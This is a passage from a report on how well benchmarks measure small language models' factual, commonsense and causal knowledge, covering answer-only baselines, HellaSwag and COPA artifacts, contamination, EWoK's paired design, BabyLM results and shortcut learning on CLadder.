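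The experiment shows that the neuron can affect dates, but not that the model normally relies on it to recall when a particular song came out. For the Jubilee Bridge, a stronger test would start with a small model that gives the right year, 1935. Researchers would change the part of its activations that represents the date to match a bridge from 1962. If the model uses that information, its answer should change to 1962, and its answer to whether the bridge was open during the Second World War should change from yes to no. Its answers about the bridge's location should stay the same, and random changes of equal size should not have the same effect.

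*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines such interventions with control tasks in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers trained probes to predict which activations from step-by-step reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

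## Benchmarks that can be passed without the knowledge they test

Many popular benchmarks can make a small model seem to know more than it does, because it can earn a respectable score from cues in the wording without the facts or common sense they are meant to test. Strict grading and failed recall can have the opposite effect.

### Guessing from names

The dispute began with LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a fact as known if a model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. Their best model was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and fills gaps in text instead of continuing it. It ranked the right word first for 32% of 34,000 facts from Wikidata. A conventional program that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences known to contain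 them scored 34%. The researchers suggested that language models might become an alternative to traditional databases of facts.

A model could get much of that 32% without knowing anything about the subject, since always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 22%. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. On dates of birth, where neither common answers nor word associations help much, BERT-large scored 1.4%.

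Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that the names in questions could reveal the answers. The smaller BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, it gave Italian. To measure the effect, the researchers first deleted every LAMA question whose answer appeared in the subject's name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three guesses.

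BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. The second filter is partly circular, because it uses BERT's own associations to choose which questions to delete and so also removes facts that BERT may really have stored. But the first filter doesn't depend on the model, and it caused most of the drop. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a code for each person or thing in place of the name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions were not simply harder. Saynova and colleagues later found the same kind of guessing in GPT-2 XL.

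### How HellaSwag got its wrong answers

HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday events. Each item gives the beginning of a video caption or how-to article and four possible endings, one of which is the real continuation. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it because BERT had quickly mastered its predecessor, SWAG. After training on SWAG's examples, BERT scored 86.7%, and it still scored 74.8% when trained and tested without the beginnings. When the words in each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A language model had written SWAG's wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise that model's style.

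Zellers and colleagues kept the method but used stronger models. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote many wrong endings for each context. The researchers then trained BERT-large on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the rest, they replaced the machine-written endings it recognised most easily, and they repeated this cycle until its accuracy stopped falling. Finally, they replaced machine-written endings that crowd workers found realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished test, and BERT-large scored 47.3%.

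The filtering removed the differences that BERT-large could detect in 2019, but later models might still find others, because people had written all the right endings and a fairly weak language model had written all the wrong ones.

### One item, scored by likelihood

One HellaSwag item is labeled "Roof shingle removal" and begins with a man sitting on a roof. In the correct ending, he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". In the other three, he wraps a pair of skis, "is ripping level tiles off", or holds a Rubik's cube.

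Evaluators usually give small models this test by likelihood scoring. If *x* is the context and an ending consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, its score is

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁)

The ending with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

A person picks the last ending because it describes removing shingles, but a model might score it highest for other reasons. Ripping off tiles would suit the scene almost as well, but "level tiles" is an odd phrase, which lowers that ending's score. In the correct ending, "roofing" makes "roof" easier to predict. Both effects would remain without the context. The context matters more for ruling out the endings with the skis and the Rubik's cube, which are ordinary objects in an unlikely place.

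### Hiding the question

The simplest check is an answer-only baseline, in which the evaluator removes *x* from the formula and scores the endings again. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues did this in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) with six models trained on the same text, ranging from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of DeepMind's Gopher. They used HellaSwag and three other tests. In PIQA the model chooses between two ways of doing a practical task, in WinoGrande it chooses which of two things a pronoun refers to, and in Social IQa it answers questions about people's feelings and reactions. The table gives the results for the model with 7.1 billion parameters.

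| Test | Chance | Answers only | With the question | Added by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 50.4% | 69.5% | 19.1 points |
| PIQA | 50% | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 points |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 52.4% | 64.6% | 12.2 points |
| Social IQa | 33% | 36.9% | 48.1% | 11.2 points |

The model scored highest on PIQA, where seeing the question helped least. Even the 44-million-parameter model got 60.2% without the questions and 62.6% with them.

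Larger models were also better at guessing. Without the questions, Gopher beat chance by 32 points on HellaSwag and 23 on PIQA, but stayed close to chance on the other two tests. Between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, the PIQA score rose by 3.1 points with the questions and 3.2 without them, so the whole gain could have come from better guessing. On HellaSwag, larger models did benefit more from the context, which added 2 points in the smallest model, 14 at 1.4 billion parameters and 22 in Gopher.

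WinoGrande is hard to pass by guessing because both candidates make sense until the reader considers the whole sentence. In "The trophy did not fit the suitcase because it is too big", either object could be too big if the first half were missing.

The difference between the scores with and without context is only a rough measure of common sense. A model may use the context even on items it could have guessed, and rejecting an absurd ending can take some knowledge of the world. Still, a model could score 70% on PIQA by understanding the tasks or without seeing them, and only the baseline can distinguish these cases.

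### What newer small models do on HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on eight models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two of 32 billion. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the prompt. Replacing the prompt with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text had a similar effect.

With the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B chose the right ending for 62% of the items. It got 43% right both with and without the prompt, which leaves 19% that it got right only with the prompt. On another 26%, it chose the same wrong ending both times. All ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly without a prompt, which would almost never happen by random guessing.

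The wrong endings contain many clues that they are wrong. Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 items in the public validation set. The model flagged grammatical errors or typos in at least one wrong ending in 39% of items, but in the right ending in only 6%. Length also mattered, as Llama 3.2 1B chose the right ending 72% of the time when it was the longest and 59% when it was not.

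Claude also judged that 21% of the items had another ending as good as the official one. Such judgements are less reliable. When two people checked 100 items for a 2026 revision of the paper, they agreed only 40% of the time on whether an item had an implausible wrong ending, and they almost never listed the same acceptable alternatives. The results without prompts do not depend on these labels.

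The 2025 version of the paper offered a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, with 1,525 of the original items. The researchers removed flawed items, those with very uneven endings, and those that at least seven of their ten models could answer without a prompt. On the remaining items, the small models' scores fell and the 32-billion-parameter models' scores rose. Without prompts, the small models scored below chance, partly because the researchers had removed many of the items they could guess. The 2026 revision no longer includes GoldenSwag.

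HellaSwag is still used. The revision cites the technical reports for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two families that include small models, as recent examples. Evaluators also still rely on other multiple-choice tests. For example, Artificial Analysis quoted GPQA Diamond scores for the Qwen3.5 models in 2026. Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on Global PIQA, the multilingual successor to PIQA, and found that it did better on items whose wrong answers contained grammatical errors, as it did on the original PIQA.

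### The same event in seven forms

A model that understands an event should be able to answer other questions about it. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains seven variants of each of 1,600 items in English and Chinese. In one item, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grips it, and in the correct ending she lifts it over her head. One variant paraphrases the item. Three others are questions about what came before the lift, why she did it, and the order of events. In one of the remaining three, she changes her mind; in another, the final sentence describes what she "will not" do; and in the last, none of the listed endings fits.

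The table shows accuracy on the English items, where chance is about 25%.

| Model | Original items | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.6% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| People | 95.6% | 96.0% |

Every Qwen2.5 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters lost about half of its lead over chance on the variants. The smallest model lost the fewest points, but it also started closest to chance. People did equally well on both versions, so the variants are not harder for someone who understands the event.

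Some of the loss comes from the form of the test. Models did well on paraphrases but averaged only 9% on the "will not" variants, far below chance. These variants keep the original right ending as a wrong answer, so a model that ignores the word "not" will choose it. The new right answer is the ending that was least plausible before, such as the woman swinging and landing in her own arms. People rarely write that someone will not do something so strange, so likelihood scoring can give this ending a low score even if the model has the relevant knowledge.

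Li and colleagues also raised average accuracy on the English variants from 41% to 60% by giving the open models they class as English three worked examples and having them reason step by step. GPT-4o outscored the small models, but the scores are not directly comparable because GPT-4o wrote its answers, while the answers of the open models in the table were scored by likelihood.

### Exam questions without the question

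The same weakness affects exam-style tests. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose MMLU answers from the options alone, but models can do this without being trained for it. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models a few examples with the questions left out, then gave them only the options from ARC (school science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, the model beat the score for always choosing the most common answer letter. The smallest model was Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and larger models generally did better.

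Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, question whether success without seeing the question is always a flaw. They examined the written reasoning of three strong models that were given only the answer choices from ARC items. Sometimes the models used shallow cues. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The engine was the correct answer, since the hidden question was about a heat-producing reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose wrongly.

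More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Reconstructing a science question from its answer options takes some knowledge of science. But the written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and the three models were far larger than those this report covers. Small models have fewer facts to reconstruct a question from, so when they answer correctly without seeing the question, they are more likely to be relying on shallow cues.

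### Has the model seen the test?

A model could also score well because its training data contains test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. The answers to HellaSwag's official test set were never released, so evaluators commonly use the validation set, whose answers are public.

Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested for memorised answers by giving models the questions with useless options. They put the right answer in all four places, left the options blank or removed them. A model could then beat guessing only if it remembered the letter of the right answer. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. This check would miss a model that remembered the wording of the answer but not its letter.

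Other evidence suggests that models can guess well without having seen the test. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training data to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the test sets, and Gopher still had high answer-only scores. In the HellaSwag audit, models often gave the same wrong answer with and without the prompt, which memorising the right answers would not explain.

Contamination may still raise some scores. Chizhov and colleagues cite an experiment in which most models lost about 10% of their accuracy on MMLU, and some up to 27%, when the answer options were reordered. The models may have memorised the letters of the correct answers, or they may have been biased towards certain positions.

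The most direct test of contamination would compare models of several sizes on old questions and on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. HellaSwag-Pro comes close. Paraphrasing its items had little effect, which counts against word-for-word memorisation. The larger Qwen2.5 models might have lost a greater share of their lead over chance than the smaller ones if they had memorised more of the test, but they did not clearly do so. However, most of the variants also change the task, so their results cannot separate the effect of contamination from the effect of that change. The new Chinese items do not help either, because the researchers made them harder until accuracy was comparable with accuracy on the English items.

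### When knowing less looks like honesty

On *TruthfulQA* (2021), larger models initially did worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern on most benchmarks. Its 817 questions target common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claim, so a vague or evasive reply can pass. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a much smaller one. The larger models were more informative, meaning their answers more often had some content.

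*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, repeats the test creators' explanation that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its misconceptions. The creators had chosen questions that GPT-3 answered wrongly, which lowered that model's score in particular. But the same trend appeared in GPT-2, GPT-J and T5, so the choice of questions does not fully explain the trend.

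On the multiple-choice version, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million, yet no model did significantly better than random guessing. The smaller model's higher score is therefore no evidence that it knew the correct answers. A model that has learned neither the fact nor the misconception should score about as well as chance, and one that has learned only the misconception should score worse.

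A similar effect appeared later in Martra's pruned Llama models, whose TruthfulQA scores rose as their MMLU scores fell. A good TruthfulQA score from a small model is weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also does well on ordinary factual questions.

### Are flawed tests still useful during training?

The 2026 revision of the HellaSwag audit discusses the defence that the benchmark can give developers a useful engineering signal even if it does not measure common sense. This defence has some merit. Likelihood scoring works for small base models that cannot yet follow instructions, and with about 10,000 items, the sampling error of a score is only about half a percentage point. In the answer-only study by Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, the six models ranked in the same order by HellaSwag score, by answer-only score and by the difference between the two. A developer who tests the same model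 every few days can tell from a rising score that its text predictions are improving.

Comparing different models by their HellaSwag scores is riskier. SmolLM2 1.7B scored 69% and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66%, but each got 21% of the items right only when it saw the prompt. SmolLM2's lead therefore came from items it could also answer without the prompt, and is not evidence that it has better common sense. Training data can also favour one model. About two thirds of the validation items come from WikiHow, so a model trained on more how-to articles may assign a higher probability to the real endings of those items.

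Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. A multiple-choice test can therefore mislead even when it is used only to compare two models.

### Building a sounder test

A researcher who uses a multiple-choice test to ask small models when a thousand minor bridges opened should publish two scores: the main one and the one models get when they see only the answer options. If models beat chance without the questions, the options should be revised. They should all come from the same kind of source, be similar in length and grammar, and make sense on their own. In the bridge test, the wrong years should come from the same period as the right one, so that the style of a name like "Jubilee Bridge" does not give away the answer.

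The researcher should also word each question in several ways and count a year as known only if the model gets it right every time. People should answer the reworded questions too, to check whether the new wording has made them harder. To check for contamination, the researcher can keep some questions private and write new ones about equally obscure bridges. The bridges need to be old enough for their opening years to be in the training data, or the test will measure how recent the data is. Tests of cause and effect need similar checks because they have many of the same flaws.

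For an instruction-tuned model, the best format is usually a free answer, with a grader that accepts "spring 1935" as well as "1935". This removes the clues in multiple-choice options and shows whether the model would give the year when asked. For small base models, which have not learned to answer questions, likelihood scoring works better with minimal pairs, two equally natural texts that differ only in the detail being tested.

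## Tests of causal and physical knowledge

Small models write about causes as easily as about simple facts such as capital cities. When a model explains why mountain tops are cold, the explanation reads the same whether the model has some grasp of how altitude affects temperature or is repeating one of the many similar explanations in its training text.

### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models recite causal facts without understanding causes. For example, a researcher could measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that one affects the other. A language model is trained on the Wikipedia article that states this conclusion. Zečević and colleagues use the word "understanding" only for learning from the measurements.

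Their argument starts from a theorem about three levels of questions defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what tends to go with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened had things been different. Under the theorem, observations alone cannot settle questions at the second and third levels unless the researcher adds causal assumptions. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation cannot show whether handing out chocolate would win a country more prizes, and national wealth is a likelier explanation for both.

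Training on text can teach a model to state causal facts, because text contains people's causal conclusions as well as their observations. A model that learns which words follow "higher altitude leads to" has learned a correlation, but one found in statements of causal facts. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models' correct causal answers come from such statements. That would also explain some of the wrong answers, since people write down false causal claims too.

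One reply is that reciting correct causal facts is itself a kind of knowledge. The formal part of the paper largely supports this, because it counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model has the right fact, whatever its source. Most people also learned why mountain tops are cold from a teacher or a book. On this view, "altitude lowers temperature" is a fact like "Oslo is the capital of Norway", and a small model should have stored the common causal facts and missed many of the rare ones. The two sides predict different results only when nobody has written the answer down, so the useful tests are those that a model cannot pass by recalling a familiar sentence.

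### COPA and its word cues

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives, 2011), an early test, gives a sentence and two possible causes or effects to choose between. In one item, a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Random guessing scores 50%.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, found that small words helped predict some of the answers. In 21% of the training items, the word "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative was correct 57.5% of the time. RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) reached 59.6% after training on the alternatives alone. They then split the 500 test items into 190 that this version of the model always got right and 310 harder ones. BERT-large, trained normally, scored 83.9% on the easy items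 and 71.9% on the hard ones.

To remove the cues, they wrote a mirrored version of every training item. The original might say that a woman hummed to herself, with "She was in a good mood" as the correct cause and "She was nervous" as the wrong one. The mirrored item would say that the woman trembled, which makes "She was nervous" correct. Each alternative is now correct once and wrong once, so its wording alone cannot predict whether it is correct.

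After training on this balanced set, BERT scored 74.7% on the easy items and 74.4% on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%. RoBERTa scored 89% on both groups. The cues had inflated the easy scores, but both models could still match causes to effects without them. Both had trained on hundreds of examples of the task, so these scores do not measure how much they had learned from ordinary text.

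### Two contexts crossed with two outcomes

Every item in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) has the same kind of balance, and the test requires no such training. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left in the first context and right in the second. The two possible outcomes are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". The first is true after Ali turns left, and the second after Ali turns right.

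If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the contexts and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the outcomes that match them, a model must satisfy two conditions:

P(*T*₁ | *C*₁) > P(*T*₁ | *C*₂)

P(*T*₂ | *C*₂) > P(*T*₂ | *C*₁)

Each condition compares the same sentence after two different contexts. Suppose a model gives these simplified probabilities:

| Outcome | After "Ali turns left" | After "Ali turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| "The piano is right of Ali" | 3% | 2% |
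| "The piano is left of Ali" | 6% | 5% |

This model always assigns "left of Ali" a higher probability, perhaps because the phrase is more common. This does not affect the score, because the test compares the numbers within each row. The first row is correct and the second is wrong, so the model gets half a point. A model that ignored the context would also average 50%. Repeating words from the context does not help either, since the correct outcome after "turns left" contains "right".

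The full test has 4,374 items in 11 areas of physical and social knowledge. Ivanova and colleagues used likelihood scoring to test 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and had 1,262 people rate how much sense each combination made. The table shows seven of the areas.

| Area | Example | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being polite or rude; respecting or insulting | 86% | 95% | 100% |
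| Material dynamics | Fabric or liquid; can fold it or pour it | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| Social relations | Who pays whom a salary; who is the boss | 76% | 86% | 99% |
| Physical dynamics | A speck on a ball rotates or not; the ball rolls or slides | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| Physical interactions | Dropped or lifted; moves towards the ground or away | 67% | 76% | 91% |
| Physical relations | Which takes up more space; which is bigger | 63% | 72% | 89% |
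| Spatial relations | Left or right | 62% | 75% | 96% |

Models did best on items about how people treat one another and worst on items about where things are. Ivanova and colleagues expected some of this, because people rarely write down what anyone can see. A novelist may explain that a remark was an insult, but will rarely mention that after a character turns left, the piano is on their right.

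The human scores are an imperfect standard. Many participants wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone would be to the south once that person turned around. Even so, people scored 95% overall, while the best model, an instruction-tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%.

### How much size matters

Model size made less difference on EWoK than in closed-book tests of rare facts. Llama 3 scored 74.6% with 8 billion parameters and 77.5% with 70 billion, or 49% and 55% after correcting for guessing between two options. On Li's factual questions, scores for similar Llama models rose with size from 39% to 57%. Mistral 7B, with a tenth as many parameters as the larger Llama 3 model, also scored 77.5% on EWoK.

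A likely reason is that basic physical and social knowledge applies to many sentences. Training text mentions dropped objects far more often than the opening year of any one bridge, and a model can reuse what it learns about them. Training data may matter as much as size. Microsoft's phi-1 and phi-1.5 both have 1.3 billion parameters, but phi-1 scored 52% and phi-1.5 scored 73%. Phi-1.5 also scored higher than people on physical dynamics, although that area has only 75 items.

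These models' answers still depend partly on particular words. Ivanova and colleagues made five versions of the test by changing names, objects and places, which should not affect the answers. The scores of phi-1.5 and phi-2 varied by about 7 percentage points between versions, while the human average varied by less than 2.

The researchers also tested a much simpler program that compares the words in each context and outcome but ignores their order. It scored only 39%, probably because many pairs of contexts contain the same words in a different order and the program cannot tell them apart. The language models tended to do better on the items where this program did well, but people did not. The paired design therefore prevents a model from passing through word associations alone, but those associations can still affect its score.

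### Impossible and unlikely events

The physical items in EWoK often have an answer that must be true. Much everyday knowledge is about what usually happens, and models do worse on it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of sentences with the same words in different roles. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

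| Model | Parameters | Possible over impossible | Likely over unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 95% | 77% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 93% | 75% |
| MPT | 30 billion | 97% | 84% |
| People | | 100% | 95% |

People scored perfectly on impossible events partly because the researchers kept only participants who rated those events clearly lower. People rated the likely and unlikely events closer together, so the second task was harder for them too. But the models' scores fell by 13 to 22 percentage points from the first task to the second, while people's fell by 5.

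A model can rule out many impossible events by learning what kinds of things perform an action. Buyers are nearly always people or organisations, so "the laptop bought" is a strange start to a sentence. A tiny network trained on a million words correctly distinguished possible from impossible events in 80% of pairs, but did no better than chance when the pairs contrasted likely and unlikely events. In those pairs, either participant could perform the action, so a model has to know which one usually does.

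Text is a poor guide to how likely events are. People write about events because they are newsworthy or funny as well as because they are common, and a boy tutoring his nanny makes a better story than a nanny tutoring a boy. In an extended set of seven models, even the smallest did well on impossible events, while performance on unlikely ones rose steadily with size. Small models should therefore make fewer absurd mistakes than plausible ones, which readers are less likely to notice.

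### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train models on no more text than a child might hear. Entrants can use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In 2024 the organisers added EWoK as a test that entrants did not know about while developing their models.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that most entries scored close to 50%. The overall winner, GPT-BERT, scored highest, at 58.4%. It scored 86.1%, within 2.5 percentage points of people, on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A model can evidently learn most of English grammar from 100 million words while learning very little about how objects and people behave.

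The organisers offer two explanations. The training text, which includes children's stories, film subtitles and conversations, may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or current designs may learn patterns of language more readily than physical properties and relationships between concepts. If the same designs scored better after training on text that describes physical events in detail, that would support the first explanation.

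Many teams first reported EWoK scores of 60% to 70%. These scores were probably inflated because the evaluation program always chose the same option when a model gave two texts exactly the same probability. After the organisers made the program choose at random in these cases, most scores fell to between 50% and 60%. The original tie-breaking rule created an apparent gain in world knowledge that was larger than the real differences between most entries.

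Later rounds brought no clear breakthrough. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that EWoK scores generally rose during training, but one of that year's entries, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), still scored near chance on EWoK. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports the highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word category, from a model that processes relations between words separately from the words themselves. But *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary measure for models of this kind, partly because its results seem noisier than those of other tests. Small differences between entries that score in the fifties are weak evidence of which model has more world knowledge.

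### What likelihood scoring can miss

All these EWoK results come from likelihood scoring. Ivanova and colleagues also asked models to rate each combination from 1 to 5, as human participants had done, but many models gave every combination the same number. The researchers counted a comparison as correct only if the model rated the sensible combination strictly higher.

| Model | Likelihood scoring | Ratings, no ties allowed |
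|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 73% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 59% |

The four models look similar in the first column and very different in the second. The low ratings do not show that the knowledge is missing, because these are base models and rating a scenario requires following instructions as well as knowing about pianos. But someone who asks a small model whether a plan makes sense will get its written judgement, not its probabilities, so likelihood scores can greatly overstate how much of the model's knowledge that person can use.

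Likelihood scoring also ignores unlisted answers, such as that the piano is behind Ali. When an answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among them. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example of "Paris" written with different capitals or spacing. A true answer with many wordings can therefore score lower than a false one with few. EWoK largely avoids this problem because it compares the probability of the same sentence in different contexts, while tests that compare two different sentences are more affected.

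A simple count of correct choices also hides how strongly a model prefers each one. Katz suggests measuring the uncertainty as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a model splits its probability 51% to 49% between two answers, the entropy is almost 1 bit, close to a coin toss. At 99% to 1%, it is 0.08 bits. Both predictions count as correct if the favoured answer is right. In Katz's experiments, entropy tended to be higher on ambiguous items. One task was to decide whether a statement makes a causal claim, which a model can do without knowing whether the claim is true.

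### Recalling a cause and inferring one

The causal parrots argument leaves open whether a model can work out a causal answer that it has never read. Two tests try to isolate this ability by making stored facts useless. Corr2Cause describes which variables are correlated and asks what causes what, according to *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026). A question might state that A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. If no other variables are involved, B must be an effect of both. If B caused them, or if the three formed a chain with B in the middle, A and C would normally be correlated too. Knowledge of the world doesn't help because the letters don't stand for anything.

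CLadder covers all three of Pearl's levels. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes it as a set of 10,112 questions and illustrates the levels with three questions about students and coffee: Do students who drink coffee get better marks? Would making students drink coffee improve their marks? Would this student have done worse without coffee? Each CLadder question states how the variables affect one another and gives the necessary probabilities, so it tests reasoning from supplied information, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. Every answer is yes or no, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

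Questions at the first two levels can have opposite answers. Suppose half the students are diligent, and 80% of the diligent students drink coffee but only 20% of the rest do. Among diligent students, 80% of those who drink coffee pass the exam, compared with 90% of those who don't. Among the rest, the pass rates are 30% and 40%. Coffee lowers the pass rate by 10 points in both groups. Yet overall, 70% of students who drink coffee pass, compared with 50% of those who don't, because most coffee drinkers are diligent.

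To find out what would happen if everyone drank coffee, a model has to keep the share of diligent students fixed:

P(pass | do(coffee)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

Without coffee, the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. "Do" marks an intervention rather than an observation of who happens to drink coffee.

Some CLadder questions use implausible causes, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs, and others use invented words, such as "zory affects gwet". CLadder reports almost no change in performance when nonsense words replace the nouns, which suggests that models were not simply recalling facts about the things named.

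### Why a high CLadder score is hard to interpret

Small models do poorly on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, unless they have been trained on it. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the test's program to generate 9,866 new questions and gave them to four models that had probably not been trained on CLadder. Qwen2.5 3B scored 52%, OLMo 3 7B 55%, Llama 3.1 8B 56% and the mid-sized OLMo 3.1 32B 64%.

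After training on 2,000 example questions with answers, all four models scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved at about the same rate as the 3-billion-parameter model, though it should have learned faster if they were learning to reason about causes. Clarke and colleagues think the models learned shortcuts. A random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only superficial features of the questions.

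Many of CLadder's questions about interventions state two probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. This shortcut would fail in the coffee example, where comparing the pass rates of 70% and 50% leads to the wrong answer. CLadder rarely includes such cases, even among questions that supply as many as seven probabilities.

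A model that has trained on old CLadder questions will do well on new ones from the same program because they contain the same patterns, so new questions are not enough to rule out contamination. Memorising HellaSwag answers, by contrast, would not help with new items.

Clarke and colleagues also tested leading commercial models, many of which score above 90%. Removing the background conditions and the description of what affects what, both of which a correct derivation needs, lowered the scores of five of these models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In a separate test, they kept those parts but removed one or all of the stated probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, and models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The first result mainly shows that the test seldom requires the causal description, because comparing the numbers is a sensible approach when nothing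 else is available. In the second test, some models may have relied on stored knowledge about familiar causes.

Removing single words gives stronger evidence of brittleness. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about different things correctly only 8% of the time, even before any word was removed.

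The commercial models scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a similar test by other researchers. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over to CounterBench. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench, so that test must contain surface patterns too. Because the random forest cannot reason and still scored far above every leading model, researchers need to check the wording of the questions and the answer key before concluding that the models cannot reason about causes.

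### Has better reasoning closed the gap?

Newer small models have improved much more at reasoning than at recalling facts. In principle, better reasoning should help with CLadder, where the question supplies every premise and the model only has to combine them. It should help less when the model never stored the causal fact it needs, just as thinking recovered few of the WikiProfile facts that models had not encoded.

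The CLadder results do not show whether this has happened. Scores have risen steadily with models' release dates, and recent reasoning models regularly exceed 90%, but copies of the test have spread across public websites over the same period. The three small models in the audit were instruction-tuned, not reasoning models, so their near-chance scores are weak evidence about small models that work through a problem before answering. A high score from a small reasoning model would be just as hard to interpret, since Qwen2.5 3B reached 94% through practice alone.

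Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping both the question-writing program and its output private, or at least comparing every model with a simple program trained on the public questions. A private test for small models could include many questions like the coffee example, where the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer. Each model could answer every question twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. If half the questions used invented words and the rest used familiar causes, the results would show whether reasoning improves the model's inferences or mainly helps it recall what it has read.

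## How fluent style misleads human and automated raters

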